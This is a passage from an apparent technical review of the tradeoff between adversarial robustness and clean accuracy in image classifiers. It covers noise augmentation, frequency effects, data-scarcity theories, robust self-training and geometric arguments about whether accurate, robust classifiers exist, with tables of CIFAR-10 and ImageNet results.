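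The flat-boundary picture explains why training against perturbations of length 0.1 protects a network from noise fifty times as long. The most severe Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has a length of 5.3, but its component in any one direction is typically only about 0.1. If the boundary lies 0.1 from an image, this noise crosses it about 15% of the time. Moving the boundary to 0.2 reduces that to 2%.

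This does not hold for fog and contrast. Accuracy on both fell even at the smallest ℓ2 budget tested, 0.01, and kept falling as the budget grew, reaching 54% on fog and 44% on contrast at a budget of 1.

### High and low frequencies

Yin and colleagues explained the split between corruptions by their frequencies. An image is a sum of wave patterns, with low-frequency waves forming broad changes in brightness, such as a pale sky above dark ground, and high-frequency waves forming fine, pixel-to-pixel detail. Natural photographs are strongest at low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it obscures the fine detail first. Blur mainly alters high frequencies, whereas fog and contrast changes mainly alter low ones.

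Noise augmentation trains a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns. The hypothesis is that adversarial training does the same, and that both kinds of network become less accurate when fog or low contrast changes those patterns.

Yin and colleagues added single wave patterns, scaled to length 4, to CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise augmentation and adversarial training both greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but increased them at the very lowest. With random noise of length 8 confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the networks trained by the other two methods.

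Yin and colleagues also trained a network without noise or attacks, using a filter to remove fine detail and leave only the lower frequencies in its input images. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 88% on glass blur, but fell from 90% to 82% on fog and from 82% to 69% on contrast. The filter alone reproduced much of the pattern seen with noise and adversarial training. It also lowered clean accuracy from 96.3% to 92.4%, so fine detail helps to classify clean CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, networks that received only high-frequency detail, almost invisible to people, still labelled more than half of the test images correctly. Such details are plausible examples of the useful but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

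Frequency alone does not explain several results. Training on noise with the same frequencies as fog lowered accuracy from 96% to 91% in the lightest fog and from 74% to 46% in the heaviest, though it should have helped if only frequency mattered. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but needs the low ones, because they carry most of the image. Fog also shrinks the differences between light and dark areas, which added noise does not do. A network that has learned to disregard small differences may then have little information left to use, which would also explain the poor results on low contrast.

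Adversarial perturbations against the ordinary network were spread across all frequencies, while those against the adversarially trained network were concentrated in the low frequencies, much as natural images are. Removing high-frequency detail therefore does not stop an attacker, who can perturb the frequencies that remain.

How much adversarial training lowers accuracy on contrast is also uncertain, because it depends heavily on the ordinary network used for comparison. Ford's ordinary network averaged 92% on contrast and Yin's 82%, so adversarial training appears to lower accuracy by 15 points compared with Ford's network and 5 compared with Yin's. On fog, the loss was about 17 points in both comparisons.

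Some training changes help with corruption without harming accuracy on fog. Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations tuned for clean accuracy, after removing its brightness and contrast changes. It reached 96.9% on clean images, 94.6% on fog and 95.3% on contrast, but did worse than noise augmentation on most kinds of noise.

The weakness at low frequencies persists even in networks with a mathematical guarantee of robustness. Randomized smoothing trains a network on noisy images and labels each test image by a vote over many noisy copies. If only two labels receive votes and the winner's share is p, no perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the outcome. This is Ford's formula with μ = 1 − p, but for the voting classifier it is a guarantee rather than an estimate. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution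 Corruptions*, measured this guaranteed distance on CIFAR-10-C. It fell least on noise, pixelation and JPEG compression. On fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast as a group, the average fell by up to 54% at the highest severity.

### How much clean accuracy noise costs

Noise augmentation has a reputation for being harmless because experimenters often use little of it. Kurakin and colleagues, who found no measurable loss on ImageNet, added at most 16 brightness levels, about 0.06 of the pixel range. Ford and colleagues went much further with Inception v3, drawing the noise level for each training image at random between 0 and a maximum:

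| Maximum noise in training | Clean training images | Clean test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.5% | 75.9% | 15.6 points |
| 0.1 | 90.8% | 75.5% | 15.3 |
| 0.2 | 89.9% | 75.2% | 14.7 |
| 0.4 | 87.7% | 74.2% | 13.5 |
| 0.6 | 86.1% | 73.3% | 12.8 |
| 0.8 | 84.6% | 72.4% | 12.2 |

The drop at 0.1 is small enough to be chance, but at 0.8 it is 3.5 points. Strong noise regularised too strictly, lowering training accuracy by more than it narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues offered this explanation for adversarial training on ImageNet, and it fits noise augmentation better than it fits PGD training on CIFAR-10.

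Kireev and colleagues found another reason why training on random noise can lower clean accuracy. In thousands of dimensions, Gaussian noise of a given strength almost always has nearly the same length. When noise of strength 0.05 is added to every CIFAR-10 image, nearly all the training copies lie between 2.7 and 2.9 from their originals, so the network never trains on clean or slightly noisy images. Its loss was lowest at almost exactly the noise level used in training and rose at both higher and lower levels, including towards zero noise. Adding noise to only half of the images largely fixed this. Clean accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.2%, even though the noise was twice as strong, and accuracy on corrupted images rose by 4.5 points. Adversarial training did not have this problem, and mixing in clean images made little difference to its accuracy on corrupted ones.

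In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the strength of the Gaussian noise and the share of noisy training images. They tested nine shares from 0% to 100%, ten times each. With noise of 0.1, clean accuracy stayed roughly level whatever the share. With noise of 0.3 or 0.5, it fell as the share grew. Most of the improvement on equally noisy test images came from making the first 5% to 10% of training images noisy. The network trained without noise reached only about 93% clean accuracy, and a more accurate one might have lost more at 0.1.

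Noise can even raise clean accuracy if the training schedule limits its influence. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) alternated five passes through clean data with one through noisy data. During the noisy pass, they scaled each weight update to 40% of the average update size in the last clean pass. They tried Gaussian noise and impulse noise, which turns random pixels fully dark or fully bright. In their ImageNet experiments, which started from trained networks, impulse noise lowered the clean error of a ResNet-50 from 25.8% to 25.1%. Gaussian noise lowered the clean error of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, from 20.1% to 19.5%.

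They favour the explanation that the noisy passes move training away from solutions that fit the clean data too narrowly, and the clean passes then restore the detail. Clean accuracy depends on the scaling. Without it, Gaussian noise on CIFAR-100 raised the clean error from 25.7% to 27.6%, although accuracy on corrupted images was better than with scaling. More frequent noisy passes could also harm clean accuracy. The gains are only one to three times the statistical uncertainty. When training already included Cutout, which hides random patches of the image, adding Gaussian noise gave no further gain on CIFAR-100 or with the ResNet-50, but it still lowered the vision transformer's clean error by 0.7 points.

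Taken together, the experiments with Gaussian noise give the following range of doses:

| Experiment | Noise | Change in clean accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Wiemann and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | one pass in six, scaled | +0.8 |
| Wiemann and colleagues, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | one pass in six, scaled | +0.3 |
| Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.1, any share of images | roughly 0 |
| Ford and colleagues, ImageNet | up to 0.1 | −0.4 |
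| Ford and colleagues, ImageNet | up to 0.4 | −1.7 |
| Kireev and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 on half of the images | −1.9 |
| Wiemann and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | one pass in six, not scaled | −1.9 |
| Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | up to 0.1 | −2.6 |
| Kireev and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 on every image | −2.6 |
| Ford and colleagues, ImageNet | up to 0.8 | −3.5 |

The same noise per pixel lowers accuracy more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. A likely reason is that ImageNet's larger images show each object with many more pixels, so a network can average out more of the noise.

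### What remains of the argument about directions

Ford's formula depends on the fact that random noise has only a tiny component towards the nearest error. Even so, noise and attacks test related properties on photographs, because both largely measure the distance to the decision boundary. An attacker reaches that boundary with a much shorter perturbation.

Random noise and adversarial attacks change a network's internal activity in overlapping directions. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, recorded how various changes to Fashion-MNIST images altered the activity of an early layer in a small network. They then added noise with the same pattern of variation to that layer and retrained the later layers. Noise modelled on the response to random Gaussian noise protected the network about as well as noise modelled on the response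 to attacks. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.04, accuracy was 69% with the Gaussian-based noise and 72% with the attack-based noise. At a budget of 0.18, it was 33% and 25% respectively. The first layers amplify some input directions more than others, so even noise that is equally strong in all directions at the input becomes strongest in the directions where the network is most sensitive, which are also useful to an attacker.

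Part of that protection may be illusory, since noise inside a network can also disrupt attacks that follow gradients. The advantage of patterned noise over plain noise was much smaller against Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Most natural changes, such as blur, produced patterns that gave little or no protection against attacks. This agrees with the results on fog and contrast, and natural degradation differs from both weak attacks and uniform noise.

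Noise augmentation can lower clean accuracy more than adversarial training when the two are used at similar strengths. By the flat-boundary formula, a 1% error rate in noise of standard deviation 0.05 corresponds to a distance of 0.12, close to the ℓ2 budget of 0.1 that Kireev and colleagues used for adversarial training. At these settings, adding noise to every training image lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points, and adversarial training lowered it by 1.5. The match is rough, because they chose the settings for accuracy on corrupted images and not to equalise robustness. Still, it suggests that noise augmentation usually seems to do little harm to clean accuracy because it usually requires much less robustness.

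Using noise training to move the boundary further away soon becomes impractical. For a flat boundary 0.5 away, the usual ℓ2 budget, a network would have to keep its error rate at 1% under noise with a standard deviation of about 0.21. That noise has an ℓ2 length of about 12 on a CIFAR-10 image, and nearly all of it hides useful information without pushing the image towards the boundary. When Ford and colleagues trained a network with noise of standard deviation 0.25, it labelled 99.4% of noisy training images correctly but only 62.2% of noisy test images. PGD training had left a similar gap on CIFAR-10 between attacked training images and attacked test images.

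## The loss explained by too little training data (2018–2021)

PGD-trained networks classify attacked CIFAR-10 training images far more accurately than attacked test images, and a gap like that often means the model had too few training examples. Schmidt and colleagues worked out how many more examples a classifier can need to be robust than to be accurate on clean data, and later work connected this shortage to the fall in clean accuracy.

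### How many examples a robust classifier needs

In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, an input has d values and a label y of +1 or −1. The input is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each value. The vector θ has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size, and σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). A learner can then classify 99% of new inputs correctly after seeing one labelled example, by multiplying the example by its label and using the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

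Robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of up to ε requires more examples. Averaging about ε²√d examples is enough, and no learning algorithm does much better than guessing with fewer than about ε²√d/log d (both figures hold up to constant factors). For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values, while ordinary learning still needs only one.

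A calculation with 10,000 input values shows the cause. Let every entry of θ be 1, with σ = 5 and ε = 0.5:

| Examples averaged | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in the worst case within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.996% | almost 0% |
| 5 | almost 100% | about 57% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 99.6% |

The learned weights equal θ plus an estimation error, which is large when examples are few. The errors in different weights mostly cancel, both on clean inputs and under random noise. Randomly moving every input value by +0.5 or −0.5 shifts the score of a classifier trained on one example by only about 255, compared with a typical score of 10,000. An attacker can choose the sign of each change so that the errors add up, which shifts the score by about 20,000. With the true weights, an attack of the same size would shift the score by 5,000 and almost always fail.

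Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again needed many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first applied a threshold to each value needed only one example. This fits the results on MNIST, where robustness was easier to learn and adding a threshold to the network greatly reduced the number of images it needed to be robust. As the team added training images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

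These results explain low robust accuracy, but they do not imply that training for robustness must lower clean accuracy.

### How a correct example can raise clean error

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) analyzes linear regression, where the model predicts a number. The labels are a noiseless linear function of the input, and perturbations leave the correct output unchanged, so a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust predictor exists. The model has more weights than training points, so many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Training selects the set with the smallest Euclidean norm. This preference among functions that fit the training data equally well is called an inductive bias.

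Their simplest example has three weights. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training point is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. This point fixes the third weight at 1 and reveals nothing about the other two, so the minimum-norm rule sets them to 0. Let the inputs have variance 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second. The clean error is the sum of the squared weight errors, each multiplied by the variance in its direction:

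1 × (1 − 0)² + 10 × (0 − 0)² = 1

Now add the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, which is also 1. The first two weights must add up to 1, and the solution with the smallest norm is 0.5 for each. The clean error becomes

1 × (1 − 0.5)² + 10 × (0 − 0.5)² = 2.75

The extra point halved the error in the first weight. But the minimum-norm rule put half of the correction into the second weight, which was already right, and the inputs vary much more in that direction. With these true weights, the extra point does harm whenever the inputs' variance in the second direction is more than three times their variance in the first.

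Raghunathan and colleagues proved that extra points with correct outputs cannot raise the clean error under any one of these conditions:

- The inputs vary equally in all directions. With both variances equal to 1, the error in the example falls from 1 to 0.5.
- The training points and extra points together span the whole space. Adding (1, −1, 0) as well leaves only the true weights, and the error is 0.
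- There is a single extra point, and it lies along one of the principal directions of the data. The point (1, 0, 0) reduces the error to 0, and (0, 1, 0) leaves it at 1.

They also showed that error can increase by a large amount only if the true function is considerably more complex than the one the learner found without the extra points.

### The staircase

A curve-fitting problem shows the same effect. The input is a single number, and the correct output is that number rounded down, so the graph of the correct outputs is a staircase. Nearly all the data lie at whole numbers, with a few points slightly above them. The learner picks the smoothest curve through its training points, as measured by the second derivative.

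Suppose the correct function is a staircase that equals x at each whole number x and stays flat for a short distance after it, and the training points are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The smoothest curve through these points is a straight line, which is also right at 9. If the curve must also stay flat for a short distance after each training point, its smoothest continuation beyond 4 is flat, so it predicts 4 at 9. The curve is now right near each training point but misses the overall trend, which matters more because most test points are whole numbers. This error disappears once the training set includes all the steps. Raghunathan and colleagues constructed a family of staircases in which the ratio of clean error with the flatness requirement to clean error without it grows at least as fast as the square of the number of steps.

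Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) also tried a staircase whose steps have no height, so the correct function is a flat line. The robust solution is then as simple as the ordinary one, and adversarial training lowered the error because it averaged out noise in the labels. Whether extra constraints help or hurt therefore depends on how complicated a function has to be to satisfy them.

### Random noise in the same models

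The three safe conditions don't cover noise augmentation in this regression, because they all assume correct outputs. When the input moves, the correct output usually moves slightly too, but a noisy copy keeps the original output. Noise therefore acts as the penalty on large weights that Bishop described. In the three-weight example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 shrinks the third weight from 1 to 0.99 and leaves the first two at 0. If the third direction has variance 1, the clean error rises from 1 to 1.0001. Noisy copies with correct outputs would instead soon span the input space and determine the true weights.

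Image labels are coarse enough that a slightly noisy copy of an image keeps the right label and can count as correct new data. In their 2020 staircase experiments, Raghunathan and colleagues found that correct new data can raise clean error when training points are few, even if the perturbations are drawn at random. A shortage of data therefore doesn't by itself explain why random noise is mostly harmless.

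High-dimensional geometry probably explains the rest. In minimum-norm regression, adding a point that the current fit already predicts correctly does not change the fit. On the staircase, which has one input dimension, a random perturbation often lands where the straight line is wrong. For an image with 3,072 values, small random noise almost never crosses the decision boundary, whereas PGD searches for perturbations that do. If networks behave roughly like the regression, noisy copies change them little because they already classify those copies correctly.

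The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the type of perturbation. Raghunathan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about 10% of their width. Clean accuracy was 94.6% without these transformations, 95.1% with random transformations and 95.0% when each update used the worst of ten random transformations. Choosing the worst of ten is a weak attack, but it raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9% without lowering clean accuracy.

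### Small and large training sets

If too little data causes the loss, the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training should shrink as the training set grows. The two main experiments seem to conflict on this. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy with few training images and lowered it with many. Raghunathan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on between 1,250 and 50,000 images, with ℓ∞ perturbation limits from 1/255 to 4/255, and found that the gap shrank as they added images.

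Part of the disagreement comes from the range of training-set sizes. Raghunathan and colleagues also found that adversarial training could slightly improve clean accuracy with only 100 CIFAR-10 images, or 1 in 500 of the training set. The two results are compatible if adversarial training slightly improves clean accuracy with very few images, lowers it most with somewhat more, and lowers it less as the set grows further.

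Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that a gap can rise and then fall in this way, although in their model adversarial training never helps. They used two Gaussian classes, a linear loss and a limit on the size of each weight. When each input value has mean ±μ and standard deviation σ, and the budget ε is below μ, the gap in clean loss grows at least until the number of examples reaches

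(σ/μ)² × max{ 3/2, 2 log(1/(1 − ε/μ)) }

and eventually shrinks towards zero. For weak features with σ = 100μ, the gap keeps growing up to at least 15,000 examples if the budget is half of μ, and up to about 46,000 if it is 90% of μ.

The MNIST results pose no further problem for this explanation. Like Tsipras and colleagues, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training helped most when the training set was small. With their better starting weights, adversarial and standard training converged to the same low error as the set grew.

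The results on CIFAR-10 still conflict. Over much of the same range of training set sizes, Tsipras and colleagues saw the loss in clean accuracy emerge as data grew, while Raghunathan and colleagues saw it shrink. Network size may explain the difference. Tsipras and colleagues used a narrow network, the same design that could not fit the attacked training images at 8/255 in 2017, and a network that has run out of capacity must lose more clean accuracy as the training set grows. The networks of Raghunathan and colleagues fitted more than 98% of the attacked training images in most cases. This explanation is only a guess, since the two experiments differed in other settings too.

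The teams also disagreed about whether unlimited data would eliminate the loss. Tsipras and colleagues expected it to persist, while Raghunathan and colleagues extrapolated their curves to zero. Neither experiment can settle the question, because both stopped at 50,000 images. In the 2020 experiments, the gap at that size was still 0.5 points at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and 1.9 points at 2/255, and it could level off before reaching zero.

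### Robust self-training

More labelled CIFAR-10 images would be expensive, but robustness mostly requires that a prediction stay the same near each image, and nobody needs a label to check that. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, turned this observation into a method called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
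2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets.

Zhai, Cai and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019). They split the robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, and only the accuracy part needs labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) tested the same idea by hiding most of the labels in existing datasets.

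Carmon and colleagues proved that unlabelled data close the gap in Schmidt's Gaussian model. A first classifier, trained on the labelled data, guesses labels for the unlabelled inputs. It makes many mistakes but is right more often than wrong. The learner then multiplies each unlabelled input by its guessed label and averages the results, which cancels the noise and preserves the class mean. The method needs only as many labels as ordinary learning. It needs more inputs in total than fully labelled robust learning, by a constant factor that is 72 in their bounds.

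For CIFAR-10, they used a classifier to select 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 itself came. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds to the clean loss a penalty for the largest change in the predicted probabilities within the budget. Raghunathan and colleagues later repeated the experiment with ordinary PGD training. All the networks below have the same design, and the budget is 8/255:

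| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training, PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | none | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |

Clean and robust accuracy both rose, so the method did not merely trade one for the other. The fair comparison for the robust networks is ordinary self-training, because it uses the same extra images. By that comparison, the gap in clean accuracy shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6 for PGD training and from 10.3 to 6.7 for TRADES. Using eleven times as many images therefore removed about 42% of the loss for PGD training and 35% for TRADES.

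Even that may overstate the effect of the data for PGD. In robust self-training, Raghunathan and colleagues gave clean and attacked images equal weight, while the 2017 network trained on attacked images alone. Mixing in clean images is known to recover some clean accuracy, but it does not explain the 12.7-point rise in robust accuracy.

The loss nearly vanished at smaller budgets. With a smaller network and a budget of 2/255, clean accuracy was 94.6% after ordinary training, 92.7% after adversarial training and 95.2% after robust self-training. There was no ordinary self-training run for this network. If ordinary self-training on the extra images had added 1.2 points, as it did for the larger network, robust self-training would still be about 0.7 points behind it.

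Guessed labels worked almost as well as true ones. On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues replaced the true labels of 531,000 extra training images with guessed ones, and adding these images to the training set still raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point. The guessed labels were still necessary, however. A variant trained only to make stable predictions on the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, without any labels for them, had a clean accuracy of 83.2%.

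Unlabelled inputs also correct the mistake in the three-weight example, because they show which directions the data vary in. Robust self-training fits the extra point while keeping its predictions on typical inputs close to those of the first model. This changes the first two weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 10/11 and 1/11, and lowers the clean error from 2.75 to 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the method never has a higher clean error than the model that supplied the labels, and its robust error is as low as its clean error. They left open whether enough unlabelled data would remove the loss in neural networks.

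The extra images have to resemble the original ones. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a clean accuracy of 90.68% and a robust accuracy of 59.12% with a newly selected set of 500,000 extra images. Going from 200,000 to 500,000 images had raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points, but as more images are taken from such a collection, fewer of the added ones belong to any CIFAR-10 class. Later methods avoided this limit by generating images.

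Extra images also help training on random noise. Carmon and colleagues replaced the worst-case perturbation with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25 and applied randomized smoothing to the trained classifier. Adding the 500,000 images raised the classifier's guaranteed ℓ2 robust accuracy by about 5 points.

### When more data widens the gap

In the Gaussian model of Chen and colleagues, once the budget exceeds μ, the gap in clean loss grows with every added example instead of closing. The robust learner drops any input value whose estimated mean is smaller than the budget. For example, if a value has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and the budget is 1.5, the estimate from one example exceeds the budget 40% of the time by luck, and the robust learner then uses the value correctly. This happens 16% of the time with 16 examples and only 2% with 64. The gap grows because more data help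 the ordinary learner use the value correctly but make the robust learner more likely to ignore it.

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, showed that more training data can raise a robust model's own clean loss, not just widen its gap to an ordinary model. As the training set grows, the loss falls, rises and falls again for perturbation budgets slightly below μ, while for budgets of μ or more it eventually keeps rising.

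Raghunathan and colleagues object that perturbations this strong change the correct output, so the conflict no longer comes from a lack of data. The objection is fair for a task in which an attacker can reverse every feature, since no classifier could then be robust. But photographs may combine strong features with weak ones that an attacker can reverse, as in the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues. The strong-attack result applies to the weak features, and extra data would only make a robust network more likely to drop them.

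### When scarce data lower even robust accuracy

Adversarial training can lower robust accuracy, which it is meant to raise. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) studies attacks that remove information about the true class, such as a small black square over part of an object. In the paper's linear model, one input value carries the signal and is either +r/2 or −r/2, and all the others are noise. The attacker can change only the signal value, by less than r/2, so perfect robustness is possible.

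With fewer examples than input values, the noise values alone can separate the training set. Adversarial training moves each example's signal towards zero, so the signal looks less useful and the learner shifts weight to the noise. For r = 12, 50 examples, 1,000 input values, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a perturbation budget of 4.5, the formula gives a robust error of about 2% after ordinary training and about 31% after adversarial training. Clean error also rises, from almost zero to about 2%.

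The same reversal appeared in photographs. Training against black squares of 2 × 2 pixels gave a higher robust error than ordinary training on small subsets of CIFAR-10 and a lower one on larger subsets. Clarysse and colleagues also had networks distinguish waterbirds from landbirds while an attacker darkened or brightened the bird. Adversarial training lowered robust accuracy with fewer than about 200 training images and raised it with more. On the smaller training sets, it made the networks slightly less likely to change their predictions under attack, but they made so many more mistakes on clean images that robust accuracy fell.

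A more exact search for the worst square during training gave worse results on small CIFAR-10 subsets, because the squares it found covered the informative part of the object more reliably. The usual ℓ∞ attacks on photographs mostly leave the visible object intact, and adversarial training against them raises robust accuracy on full-sized datasets.

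## Whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust (2018–2026)

Measured distances between photographs suggest that an accurate and robust classifier exists, although training may be unable to find it. Tsipras and colleagues suspected that the task itself forces the loss of clean accuracy. Several theorems from 2018 seemed to support them by showing that almost every input lies close to one the classifier gets wrong. But the theorems assume that inputs spread widely through the space, and photographs do not seem to.

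### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task with a known perfect solution. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the label identifies the sphere. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new points. Using PGD, they still found points on the spheres that the network misclassified. The nearest such point was on average 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

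They proved that errors must be this close whatever the network. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error in d dimensions is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d

The average distance to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a single cap around one pole. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies near the equator, so even a cap covering 1% of the surface extends almost to it. In 500 dimensions, this limits the average distance to about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of 1 in 10 million. Ford's limit for Gaussian noise uses the same kind of argument, but this limit applies to clean inputs. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the average distance to the networks' errors was close to the limit.

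This result does not explain why adversarial training would lower clean accuracy. On the spheres, a classifier can increase the distance from a typical point to its nearest error only by making fewer errors, so a more robust classifier has to be more accurate.

A simpler network in the same study shows how a classifier can be almost perfect on average and still vulnerable to attack. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and the network makes no errors if all of them lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was below 1 in 10 billion. For a typical input, the effects of coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out, but an attacker can cause an error by moving the input along the axes where the coefficients are wrong. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network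 at a perfect solution and continued ordinary training, the average loss fell while the worst-case loss rose, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

### What the theorems assume about the data

Gilmer's limit applies only to classifiers that make some errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to perfect classifiers. Their inputs lie in a cube that contains every image with pixel values between 0 and 1. Let U be a class's highest probability density, where 1 means that the class covers the cube evenly. Take a class to which the classifier assigns less than half of the cube. A random member of it is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

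1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

in the form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give. If U is 1, a perturbation of length 1 is enough for more than 99% of images, although the diagonal of the cube for CIFAR-10 has a length of 55.

The guarantee depends heavily on U. If a class used only half of the range of each pixel value, its density would be 2³⁰⁷² times the uniform density, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 26. For ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, the formula also gives no guarantee, because the probability it produces is negative even when U is 1.

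Real images are far from evenly spread, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Shafahi and colleagues showed that adding dimensions does not by itself make robust classification harder. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that doubling the width and height doubles the ℓ2 perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier. The ℓ2 length of the image also doubles, so the task is no harder. Networks trained in the ordinary way were still more fragile on the larger digits, which they attributed to the training process. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. The CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, probably because photographs vary in more complicated ways than digits.

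There is direct evidence that geometry is not what limits robustness on MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of errors that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was 1.3. A classifier could therefore be about five times as robust at a similar error rate.

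Later theorems of this kind cover more types of classifier. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), for example, covers convolutional networks with random weights. But the doubt about the data remains. Pal and colleagues proved that adversarial examples are avoidable only if at least one class has most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured this kind of shrinkage in photographs. It makes U grow exponentially, and Shafahi's formula may then guarantee nothing. This removes a proof that robust classifiers are impossible, but it doesn't prove that they exist, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

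### Distances between differently labelled images

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) take human vision as proof that accurate and robust classifiers exist. The argument is somewhat circular, since people also supply the labels that define a correct answer.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between differently labelled images in four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which contains a subset of the ImageNet classes. If two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can turn both into the same image, and no classifier can label both correctly after the attack.

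| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

Every distance is at least three times the budget, and twice would be enough. MNIST's distance is also at least twice the more common budget of 0.3. These figures exclude a few bad images. Yang and colleagues removed 3 of the 73,257 images in SVHN, which were a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. They also removed three duplicate pairs and two very noisy images from Restricted ImageNet.

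They then described a classifier that is accurate and robust whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. It measures the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class and returns the closest class. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the rest, so the label cannot change. With the CIFAR-10 figures, an attack of size 0.031 leaves an image at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other.

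This classifier requires every possible image of each class. If it has only the training images, it can misclassify a new image of a frog. The nearest training image with another label is at least 0.220 away, but the nearest training image of a frog may be even further away. ℓ∞ distance can also overstate how different two images are, because it depends only on the single pixel value that differs most, so two nearly identical pictures can be far apart.

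Yang and colleagues did conclude that the conflict is not inherent in image classification. In Tsipras's artificial problem, by contrast, the two classes overlap, and the attacker's budget is large enough to exchange their weak features. To see what goes wrong in training, they measured how steeply each CIFAR-10 network's output changed near the test images:

| Training | Clean training images | Clean test images | Attacked training images | Attacked test images | Steepness |
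|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 93.8% | 0% | 0% | 426 |
| PGD | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
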